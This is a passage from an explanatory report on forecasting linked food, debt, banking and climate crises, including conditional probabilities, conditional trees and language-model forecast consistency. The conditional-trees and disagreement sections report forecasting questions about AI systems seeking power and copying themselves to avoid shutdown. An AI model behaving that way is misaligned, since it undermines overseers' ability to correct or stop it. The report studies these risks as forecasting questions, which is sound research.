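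Greenwood and colleagues also show that a looser rule misses fewer crises but raises more false alarms. Their looser "yellow zone" requires only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Rule for giving a warning | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Red zone in both sectors | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
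| Red zone in business | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Red zone in either sector | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Yellow zone in either sector | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

Each warning in the table covers one country in one year. A long boom produces several warnings in a row, so there are fewer separate episodes than warnings.

Business red zones gave 34 correct warnings and 41 false ones, so tightening bank rules in response is worthwhile if a needless intervention costs less than about four-fifths of what a timely one saves. Greenwood and colleagues found that growth was close to normal after false alarms, which suggests no hidden damage in those cases, but this does not measure what intervention would have cost.

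Using the business red zone to forecast crises improves the Brier score only slightly over the base rate. A crisis followed within three years in about 12 percent of all country-years. A forecaster who gave a 45 percent chance of a crisis in the red zone and 10 percent everywhere else would have had a Brier skill score of about 0.07. Being in the red zone is a good reason to worry about a particular country, but the zone covers just 6 percent of country-years, and most crises began outside it.

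Hindsight could also have improved these figures, because the researchers knew about 2008 when they chose their definitions. To allow for this, they set the thresholds for each year using only earlier data. The business red zone then raised the three-year chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and the household red zone by 24 instead of 30. Ending the analysis in 2000 hardly changed the business result and strengthened the household one. The basic idea also predates the 2008 crisis, since the economists Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe reported in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

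The method needs separate figures for business and household debt, which only 84 of the 190 countries in the IMF's database report. It may therefore be unusable for many of the poorer countries where drought and debt coincide.

### Which countries suffered most in 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others. This should have been easier than forecasting a crisis, because they already knew that one had happened and when. They estimated its severity in 107 countries from changes during 2008 in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and the exchange rate. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including house prices, bank regulation, credit growth and foreign reserves.

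Only one of these factors, the rise in share prices before the crisis, reliably predicted how badly a country suffered. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning models are unlikely to succeed, because a useful model must also predict when a crisis will happen.

They considered three reasons for the failure. The causes might have differed from country to country, but this seems unlikely because so many crises began at almost the same time. A global shock might have hit countries regardless of the weaknesses the model measured. Or a shock might have started in one country, probably the United States, and spread through links that the model left out.

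Greenwood and colleagues provide some support for the last two. In 2007 Germany was far from either red zone, but 33 percent of the countries in their sample were in the business red zone and 36 percent in the household one. When they added the share of overheated countries to their model, it gave Germany a 37 percent chance of a crisis within three years, and one began in 2008. That estimate was made in hindsight and probably depends heavily on the 2008 crisis itself, since worldwide credit booms are rare. Still, it shows why a forecaster should look at a country's neighbours and lenders as well as its own accounts.

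The choice of year may also explain part of Rose and Spiegel's result. In An and colleagues' list, 9 countries had a recession in 2008 and 40 in 2009, so measuring changes during 2008 leaves out much of the damage. In *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, Frankel and Saravelos (2012) measured the shock from late 2008 to early 2009 and found that foreign-currency reserves were a useful indicator, with countries that held more in 2007 less likely to be hit.

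This result is more persuasive than most such findings because Frankel and Saravelos took their indicators from more than 80 earlier papers, in which reserves had been prominent, instead of looking for ones that suited the latest crisis. However, Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, extended their own analysis to 2009 and still found few reliable indicators, although countries with current-account surpluses, which earn more abroad than they spend there, seemed better protected. Reserves and surpluses both give a country foreign currency to draw on when lenders withdraw. A shortage of foreign currency is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it is unlikely to rank countries accurately.

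### How banking and currency crises feed each other

A forecaster who expects a banking crisis should usually raise the chance of a currency crisis too. Kaminsky and Reinhart (1996), in *The Twin Crises*, found that banking problems helped to predict currency crises, but not the other way around. In the later journal version, Reinhart and Kaminsky (1999) describe a spiral in which banking problems usually come first and the currency crisis then makes them worse.

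Foreign debt is one way this can happen. Suppose a country's banks owe $10 billion abroad when a dollar costs 10 pesos, so their debt is worth 100 billion pesos. Depositors lose confidence in the banks and move their savings into dollars, which pushes the price of a dollar up to 15 pesos. The banks now owe 150 billion pesos, but their loans to local customers are worth no more than before, which gives more depositors reason to move their savings too.

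The two versions of the paper differ in how much they emphasize this spiral. The earlier one stresses common causes over a direct effect of banking crises on the currency. Governments had often deregulated finance before the crises, and the later version adds that the crises tended to begin as a long boom turned into a recession. Both accounts can be true, since the same boom may weaken the banks and the currency, which may then damage each other. The difference matters mainly to a government that hopes to save its currency by rescuing its banks.

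Researchers also disagree about what counts as one crisis. One widely used list counts Europe's troubles in 2008 and 2010–2011 as a single crisis, while the list Greenwood and colleagues used counts two. Across three such lists, the chance that a crisis begins in a given country and year ranges from 2.6 to 4.0 percent. A forecaster using a list that splits long episodes would estimate that one crisis leads to another more often.

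The credit indicator is little help in predicting the second crisis in a sequence. Seven of the nine crises that had no yellow-zone warning, including Japan's in 1997 and Portugal's in 2011, came soon after an earlier crisis. By then credit and asset prices had usually stopped booming, so a forecaster who relied on the indicator would have thought the danger had passed. Greenwood and colleagues suggest looking for separate indicators of relapse.

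### Why the year is harder to forecast than the danger

The poor recession forecasts and the fairly good crisis probabilities are compatible. In the business red zone, a crisis began within the first year in 13 percent of cases, in the second year in another 13 percent, and in the third in about 19 percent. The best single guess for each year was therefore "no crisis", even though the chance of a crisis within three years was about 45 percent.

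Output followed a similar pattern. Greenwood and colleagues found that GDP never fell by 2 percent or more in the year after a business red-zone reading. It fell that much within three years in 28 percent of cases and within four years in 40 percent. It was usually reasonable to forecast continued growth for the next year in these countries, even though the risk of a large fall within a few years was already high.

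The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. If a warning counts as correct only when a crisis follows within three years, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms. An official who tightened mortgage rules in 2002 would have had to defend the decision through several years of rising house prices.

The two records probably differ less than they appear to. An and colleagues graded forecasts that people had published in advance, whereas Greenwood and colleagues calculated their probabilities from crises that had already happened. The two studies also cover different events, since many recessions involve no banking crisis. The IMF's tracking exercise comes closest to testing vulnerability models in real time, and only one model clearly did well in it.

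For an economy in the business red zone, 27 percent is a sensible starting estimate of the chance of a banking crisis within two years. That figure doesn't apply to the chance that a government will default after a failed harvest, because such a default can happen without a credit boom.

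## Estimating how one crisis changes the odds of another

To forecast a default after a failed harvest, a forecaster has to estimate directly how much the failed harvest changes the odds of default. Records of droughts, price spikes and defaults are long enough to give a base rate for each, but few countries have suffered all three together. Forecasters therefore usually break the joint event into steps and estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

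### The chain rule

For three events, the *chain rule* is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a severe drought, a 20 percent chance of a food price spike and a 15 percent chance of a debt crisis over the next two years. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them would be 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15, or 0.3 percent. Now suppose a price spike is 50 percent likely if there is a drought, and a debt crisis is 40 percent likely if both occur. The chance of all three is then 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 percent, nearly seven times as high.

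The 2 percent estimate is much less certain than it looks, because errors in the two conditional figures multiply. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the answer could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.5 percent. Even 0.9 percent is three times the figure for unrelated events, so a rough guess at how the crises affect each other is better than treating them as unrelated.

A fuller version of the calculation covers every combination of drought and price spike:

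| Drought | Price spike | Chance of this combination | Chance of a debt crisis if it happens | Chance of this combination and a debt crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| No | No | 75% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 15.0% |

A debt crisis with a price spike but no drought is more than twice as likely as the cascade from drought to default. An emergency fund that pays out only after a drought would therefore miss most of the cases in which food and debt trouble coincide.

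### Checking that the numbers fit together

The last column has to add up to the 15 percent that the forecaster first gave for a debt crisis. If the forecaster had put the chance of a debt crisis at 15 percent instead of 10 in the bottom row, the column would add up to almost 19 percent, and at least one number would have to change. It usually makes sense to keep the base rates, which are based on the longest records, and adjust the guesses about the links.

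A forecaster can also check a link in reverse. In this example, drought and a price spike coincide 5 percent of the time and spikes happen 20 percent of the time, so a quarter of all spikes should come with a drought. If only a tenth of the country's past spikes did, that would match how often drought occurs overall. This would suggest that drought makes no difference to prices there, and the forecaster would need a good reason to keep the 50 percent estimate.

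*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules of this kind. One limits both how low and how high the probability of two events both happening can be. If two crises are each 70 percent likely, the chance of both is at least 40 percent, because the two probabilities add up to 140 percent and the amount above 100 percent has to be overlap.

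Inconsistent estimates can be useful. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by a Metaculus employee about joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, gives the example of an expert who quickly puts the chance of an event at 10 percent. The expert then estimates the chance of that event with and without a related event, and these figures imply 13 percent. The post treats the 13 percent as a clearer statement of what the expert believes. That seems reasonable if the 10 percent was a snap judgement, but less so if it came from a long record.

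None of these checks would catch the 0.3 percent estimate, because probabilities calculated as if the crises were independent are always consistent with one another. Finding the error requires evidence about how the crises are linked.

People also make the opposite error, the *conjunction fallacy*, which is to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. "Drought ruins the harvest, bread prices double, protests force the government to pay for subsidies, and it defaults" can't be more likely than "the government defaults", because the whole story happens only if the government defaults. But the story may sound more convincing, because each step explains the next.

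Skilled forecasters make this mistake too. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents' first answers often implied that two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. The survey software checked for this and asked for a revision. Anyone collecting conditional forecasts with a spreadsheet can do the same.

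### Asking and scoring conditional questions

On the forecasting website Metaculus, a conditional question pairs a "parent" question with a "child" question. The parent is a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a drought. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming the parent's answer is yes and once assuming it is no. The child can be another yes-or-no question or a question about a quantity, such as the price of maize next June.

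Only one of the two answers can be scored. If the rains are good, the forecast for a drought year is void, and Paleka and colleagues record its outcome as "None" instead of "yes" or "no". If the condition has a 10 percent chance of occurring, about two of twenty such questions can be scored, and there is a 12 percent chance that none can. Nearly all the answers for years without drought can be scored, but they test knowledge of ordinary years. The link from drought and a price spike to a debt crisis is even harder to test, because its condition has a 5 percent chance of occurring, so only about one question in twenty can be scored.

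A few scored answers are very weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a price spike a 50 percent chance if there is a drought, another gives 20 percent, and the true chance is 50 percent. It would take about 45 droughts before the gap between their Brier scores was clearly larger than luck could produce. If a drought occurs in about one question in ten, that would require about 450 questions.

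Scoring forecasts of the joint event instead avoids void questions, but the probabilities are so small that good and bad forecasts get almost the same score. If the true chance of all three crises is 2 percent, a forecaster who says 0.3 percent does worse than one who says 2 percent by an average of only 0.0003 points. Telling the two apart would take around 1,100 independent cases.

With a milder definition of "drought", such as the driest third of years, about seven of the twenty questions can be scored, though they test a weaker link between the crises. Asking about many countries also helps, provided that a single El Niño does not determine most of the answers.

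Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it is scored against. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts as a way to avoid self-defeating prophecies, such as a famine warning that brings in aid and so prevents the famine. Its example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) temperature projections for different levels of air pollution. It also points out that the forecast may influence which condition comes true, so a forecaster who is graded only on the forecast for that condition has some incentive to push events towards the condition that is easier to predict.

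### A conditional probability need not be a causal effect

Suppose that in a second invented country a food price spike does nothing to the government's finances, but an oil shock tends to cause both a spike and a debt crisis. The oil shock has a 25 percent chance. With it, a spike is 50 percent likely and a debt crisis 45 percent. Without it, the figures are 10 and 5 percent. Overall, a spike is then 20 percent likely and a debt crisis 15 percent, as in the first country, and the chance of both is:

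0.25 × 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.06

The chance of a debt crisis if there is a food price spike is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, twice the usual 15 percent. If there is no spike, it is about 11 percent. A bank that holds the country's bonds should therefore worry when food prices jump. But a finance minister who takes these figures to mean that spikes cause debt crises might release grain from the national reserve to stop the spike, expecting the risk of a debt crisis to fall from 15 to 11 percent. The risk would stay at 15 percent, because releasing grain would have no effect on oil.

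Researchers write P(debt crisis | spike) for the chance of a debt crisis when a food price spike is observed, and P(debt crisis | do(spike)) for the chance if someone causes a spike from outside. Estimating the second requires either an experiment or an argument that no common cause explains the link between spikes and debt crises. A planner should ask which one a forecaster meant, since "if food prices spike" could mean either.

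### Conditional trees

A forecaster predicting whether a country will default in five years has hundreds of indicators to choose from. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested a way to find the most informative indicators. FRI tested it on the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, but the method would work the same way for a debt crisis.

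A *conditional tree* starts from today's estimate of the outcome and branches at each event that would change that estimate. McCaslin and colleagues built theirs from interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of the outcome, then thought of events that could happen by about 2030, were at least 10 percent likely and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best event, made it more specific and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. Most repeated the exercise for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070, following a path of increasingly strong warning signs. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

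The interviewers found that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones. They wished they had also asked how likely each event was. The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and FRI then chose a shorter list of questions for them to consider for about 20 minutes each. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

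#### How FRI measured the value of a question

A question is valuable if its answer is likely to change the forecast by a lot. Let *p* be the current probability of the outcome and *q* the probability after learning the answer. FRI measures the size of the change with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of the question is the average change over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is:

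value = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p)

FRI then divides this by the value of learning the outcome itself, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that answering the question is expected to remove.

In the country with the oil shock, learning whether food prices will spike would move the chance of a debt crisis from 15 percent to either 30 or 11 percent, removing about 4.5 percent of the uncertainty. The collapse of the country's largest bank might raise the chance of a debt crisis to 60 percent, but if the collapse is only 1 percent likely, learning whether it will happen would remove 1.3 percent of the uncertainty. The measure works equally well whether or not the link is causal, and FRI did not ask its experts to consider only causal links.

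The four probabilities have to be consistent for this to work. FRI asked for only three (the outcome, the event, and the outcome if the event happens), and the fourth follows from them. Agrawal's co-author accepts inconsistent answers and treats them as a sign that the question was informative. This is risky because an irrelevant question can then appear informative. If someone first gives the outcome a 10 percent chance, then gives it 13 percent whichever way the question is answered, the question is irrelevant to the outcome, yet by the formula it removes 1.4 percent of the uncertainty.

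#### What the questions achieved

The table shows the superforecasters' average ratings of the five best questions from the trees and of two that were popular on forecasting websites.

| Event | Source | Chance | Factor by which it would raise the risk | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response does not reduce the danger | Trees | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
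| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or housing by 2030 | Trees | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Trees | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power by 2050 | Trees | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that small groups could make an extinction-level pathogen | Trees | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
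| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030 | Popular | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | Popular | 53% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Nine of the 13 tree questions that the superforecasters rated in detail scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, tree questions were on average nine times as informative as popular ones, a difference that chance would produce about 2.5 percent of the time. Among questions that settle later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

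The way FRI selected the questions favoured the trees. It chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them, but chose most of the tree questions from a pool of 75, partly because the same eight superforecasters had already rated them as informative. McCaslin and colleagues also say it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions does better than a list of popular ones.

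A single person's answer could also have a large effect on the average. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5 percent chance that AI would shut people out of money or voting, but that if it did, the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. For that person, the question removed 25 percent of the uncertainty, which raised the average for the question from about 0.5 percent to 3.6 percent.

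The averages in the table can be inconsistent even if each forecaster's figures are consistent. They include a 16 percent chance of an event that multiplies the risk of an outcome by 13. No single forecaster could consistently give both figures, because 0.16 × 13 is more than 1, which would make the event and the outcome together more likely than the outcome overall. It is safer to estimate a joint probability by applying the chain rule to each person's figures and then averaging the results.

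FRI avoided this problem in a later survey by asking about complete combinations. Seven superforecasters considered all sixteen possible combinations of outcomes for four of the best questions. They gave each combination a probability, with the total fixed at 100 percent, and then estimated the chance of extinction in each. The average estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. This approach suits a handful of crises, but each additional crisis doubles the number of combinations, so ten crises would need 1,024.

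The average estimate of the risk was also higher in this survey (0.94 percent) than in the main one (0.25 percent), almost entirely because two people had raised theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself could explain the change. If it was the exercise, the forecasters may have noticed dangers they had overlooked, or the detail may have made the danger seem more plausible than it is, but the survey can't show which.

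The experts thought extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI had shut many people out of money or voting by 2030. In a discussion of the study, a reader named Will Aldred asked why, since such an event might also shock governments into taking the danger seriously. The event could be evidence that AI is dangerous and still reduce the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another of its studies, a similar group had expected deadlier warning events to lower the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

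The trees therefore produced questions that eight people expected to find informative. In August 2024, FRI put the main question, four of the indicators and four conditional pairs on the forecasting website Metaculus (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). FRI can start to check in 2030 whether those eight people change their minds as they predicted. A trial on food or debt could give an answer within a year or two. A simpler version would probably be enough, since FRI thinks one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient.

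### Questions that explain disagreement

Two forecasters who give very different odds of a crisis may expect different things to happen soon, or they may expect the same things and draw different conclusions. FRI tried to find out which was true of AI risk through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in 2023, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

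The two groups' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Several people attributed their change to outside events. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. FRI scored each question by comparing two people's current disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. The near-term economic effects of AI, a common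 subject of debate, did not seem to matter much to either side.

Much of the disagreement was about timing and how the world works. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. For a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

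Someone comparing two forecasts of a food and debt crisis therefore has reason to ask both forecasters for their conditional estimates before debating the overall probability. If they agree that a drought would make default 40 percent likely but disagree about how likely a drought is, next season's rainfall will resolve much of their disagreement. If they agree on the chance of a drought but put the chance of default after one at 10 and 40 percent, more rainfall data will not help. The study is weak evidence of how often each kind of disagreement occurs in practice, because FRI chose its 22 participants for their strong disagreement about an unusually remote question.

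### How accurately people and language models answer joint questions

Researchers have barely tested people on conditional questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. Most of the evidence on joint forecasts is about language models, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

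*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of forecasts. Half of its 1,000 questions were originally joint questions, which paired two events and asked for the chance of each of the four combinations, such as a recession with a record share price and a recession without one. On single questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best language model had 0.122 (lower is better). When joint questions were included, the scores were 0.076 and 0.130, so the gap roughly doubled.

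That result is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because nobody asked the superforecasters any joint questions. Karger and colleagues multiplied their answers to the single questions, as if the events were independent, and this still beat all the 2024 models tested. Many of the pairs came from long lists of unrelated questions, so most of those were probably close to independent, and the test contained few strong links. It remains unclear how well people would judge linked events such as drought and default, where multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

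The fall in the superforecasters' score from 0.096 to 0.076 does not mean that joint questions are easier, either, because scores for joint and single questions are comparable only when each is measured against its own baseline. Only one of the four combinations in a joint question can happen, so a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each one 25 percent scores 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent on a single question.

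Models have since improved greatly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company behind the superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. FRI concedes that its adjustment for the age of those forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026. The announcement doesn't report results for joint questions separately, so it doesn't show whether the earlier weakness remains.

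#### Tests of consistency

A consistency test doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so it is useful for crises that may be years away. Paleka and colleagues asked models for the chance of one event, the chance of a second if the first happened, and the chance of both, each in a separate conversation. Multiplying the first two answers should give the third. They counted only errors at least as serious as giving an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, made such errors in 41 percent of cases based on forecasting websites and 66 percent of those based on news stories.

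Models that followed the rule more closely tended to forecast better. The correlation between rule violations and Brier scores was 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Better models may simply be better at both following the rule and forecasting, and compliance with some other rules had almost no relation to accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

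More recent models still have trouble when events are linked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about the next day's share prices. One model gave a 40.0 percent chance of a small fall and a 38.3 percent chance of a small rise, but an 81.7 percent chance of one or the other. If each bet paid $1, someone could buy the two separate bets for 78.3 cents, sell the combined one for 81.7 cents and keep the difference whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*, and probabilities are coherent only if nobody can make one against them.

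Their measure of incoherence is also the minimum amount by which each answer must be allowed to move for the set to become coherent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about two companies jointly as well as separately added about 0.24 points to its incoherence. That is small for most purposes, but not when the joint event has a 2 percent chance.

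Showing the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, while telling it to count them itself and then use its judgement made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline also made them less coherent. Giving a model the base rates probably works better for crisis forecasts than telling it to work them out.

The best results so far come from reconsidering the reasoning behind inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answer groups of related questions and explain each answer. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's answers and explanations and revise the forecasts together. On about 1,600 new questions, the revisions cut the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent.

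Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed all inconsistency but cut the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Averaging ten separate attempts at each question cut it by 6.6 percent. When the smaller model was given the forecasts without the explanations, the improvement fell to 2.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning in the explanations. A human forecaster whose figures for drought, prices and debt are inconsistent should probably also go back to the evidence for each figure before adjusting any of them.

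Yuan and colleagues' method covers only strict logical relations, such as the fact that a candidate who wins by 5 points has also won by at least 1. A drought makes default more likely but does not guarantee it, so the method cannot help forecasters decide whether the chance of a debt crisis after a drought and a price spike is 40 percent or 15 percent.

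## Linking scenarios across food, climate and finance

Giving a probability to every combination of outcomes is practical for only a handful of crises at once. An analyst following rainfall, harvests, trade, public finances and banks together usually has to drop most of the probabilities and work with scenarios. One way to link scenarios is to feed each model's output into the next, so that warming leads to a smaller harvest, then a higher price, then a budget gap. Another is to judge how each condition affects the others and look for combinations in which the conditions reinforce one another.

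### Passing one model's output to the next

Linking models in a chain lets specialists keep using their own. FEWS NET's analysts do something similar by hand when they turn an assumption about rain into a projected food insecurity phase. But errors in one model carry into the next, as happened when Kornhuber and colleagues fed a crop model simulated weather that was too mild.

Analysts also lose information if they pass on a single figure. Suppose a country has an 80 percent chance of a normal harvest and a 20 percent chance of one that is 30 percent smaller. The average is a harvest 6 percent below normal. If the country's grain stores can cover a 10 percent shortfall, an economist who receives only the average will budget nothing for imports, despite the 20 percent chance of a large bill. Analysts can avoid this by passing on the full set of simulated harvests and running the economic model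 on each.

### From emissions to bank losses

The best-known linked scenarios in finance come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The fifth set of long-term scenarios starts with assumptions about climate policy (NGFS, 2024). A model of energy use and the economy turns these into emissions and a carbon price, and a climate model turns the emissions into temperature and rainfall. A *damage function*, an equation fitted to past data, then converts the temperature and rainfall into lost output. Finally, a macroeconomic model estimates the effect on GDP and other variables that banks need.

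The damage function greatly affects the results. In the previous set, climate change and climate policy together reduced world GDP in 2050 by 2 percent if the world reached net zero emissions by then, and by 5 percent under current policies. In the 2024 set, the losses were 7 and 15 percent. These losses are relative to a world without climate change, and the economy still grows in every scenario.

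Most of the increase came from replacing the damage function. The old function calculated damage from average temperature alone. The new one added rainfall and temperature swings, and it allowed a climate shock to hold back output for up to ten years. Losses rose even though NGFS had switched from pessimistic assumptions about warming and damage to median ones.

The new function came from a *Nature* study by Kotz and colleagues, who retracted it in December 2025. NGFS (2025) explains that critics had found the results sensitive to one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. They also thought the study understated its uncertainty by ignoring how closely neighbouring regions resemble one another. PIK, the Potsdam institute where the study originated, reports in *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* that the corrected estimate of lost output by mid-century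 is 17 percent instead of 19.

That correction is small, but the episode shows how a flaw in one part of a chain of models can affect many users. Every bank that had used the long-term damage estimates had to reconsider them, however good its own model was. The parts of the scenarios that concern only climate policy, such as carbon prices, were mostly unaffected. NGFS plans to use an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

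Central banks and supervisors add the last link, from the economy to bank losses. Abbondanza, Caccavaio and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating climate risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, took the 2025–2027 part of an NGFS scenario in which governments carry out their emissions pledges. They combined it with the severe recession that European regulators had already used to test banks.

The researchers estimated each firm's energy use from its share of its industry's revenue. They then assumed that firms borrow to invest in cleaner energy, which raises their debts and lowers their profits. Firms' chance of default rose by half on average over the three years, and by a median of 91 percent in energy-intensive industries. The researchers used loan records to identify which banks had lent to those firms. The extra losses reduced the banks' ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by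 0.74 percentage points.

The researchers used real floods to estimate the effect of physical damage. A loan to a flooded firm was 0.7 percentage points more likely to go bad in the next quarter than a loan to a similar firm just outside the flooded area. Firms that stayed dry in affected municipalities also became riskier, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. They then imagined floods in 2,786 municipalities, whose firms account for 36 percent of the loans studied. The recession and the floods together reduced the capital ratio by 4.87 points, about 0.77 more than the recession alone. For 7 percent of banks, the climate losses exceeded 2 points, and these were not generally the banks that the recession hit hardest.

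The retraction should make little difference to the flood result, which depends almost entirely on the local effects of real floods. A bigger limitation is that those floods happened between 2021 and 2024, when the European economy was growing. A flood might do much more damage to firms that a deep recession had already weakened, so the test probably misses part of the interaction between its two shocks.

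### The criticism that climate scenarios understate compound shocks

NGFS has made this criticism of its own work. NGFS's *Compound Risks* (2023), a note that Kornhuber helped to write, warns that many models of climate damage, including those behind the NGFS scenarios, leave out compounding. It says this may contribute to "a potentially severe underestimation of losses". The note measures the missing part with a ratio:

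compound risk multiplier = loss from both shocks together / sum of the losses from each shock alone

Ranger and colleagues, whose 2021 work the note describes, simulated a pandemic combined with a flood in one middle-income country and with a typhoon in another. The multiplier, which is the combined loss divided by the sum of the separate losses, peaked at more than 130 percent. If a pandemic alone would cost 6 percent of GDP and a flood alone 2 percent, a multiplier of 130 percent means that the two together would cost 10.4 percent instead of 8. In the simulations, uncertain firms postponed investment and banks charged more for loans, which slowed the recovery.

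The 130 percent figure is a peak, not an average, and it comes from a model whose designers chose how firms and banks react. It shows how compounding could work but is weak evidence of its usual size. The effect can also be small, because rebuilding may be easier in an economy with idle workers and equipment than in one already at full capacity. The note says there is little data on the economic effects of compound shocks. Of the 26 central banks and supervisors that NGFS surveyed, 25 agreed that compound risks are important to consider, which shows demand for better scenarios but doesn't measure how wrong the current ones are.

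Other critics object to how smooth the scenarios are. CGFI (2023), a British research centre on green finance, concludes that they are not stress scenarios, because the models behind them are built to find the cheapest path to a climate goal and leave out much of the disruption. Aguais and Forest (2023), in *Climate-change scenarios require volatility effects to imply substantial credit losses*, argue that credit losses come from sudden shocks rather than gradual changes in trend. A World Bank paper, *Assessing Financial Risks from Physical Climate Shocks*, adds that banks' troubles can feed back into the economy, which a one-way chain of models cannot show.

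These objections are convincing for anyone planning for the next few years. A loss of 15 percent by 2050, spread evenly over 25 years, slows growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Most borrowers could adjust to that, but many could not survive losing 15 percent of their income in one year.

NGFS responded in 2025 with separate short-term scenarios. The investment news outlet IPE reported one response that credited the new scenarios with adding combinations of climate disasters and feedback between banks and the economy, but called for significant further improvements. NGFS still lists polycrises among the omissions from its 2024 long-term scenarios.

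### Cross-impact analysis and cross-impact balances

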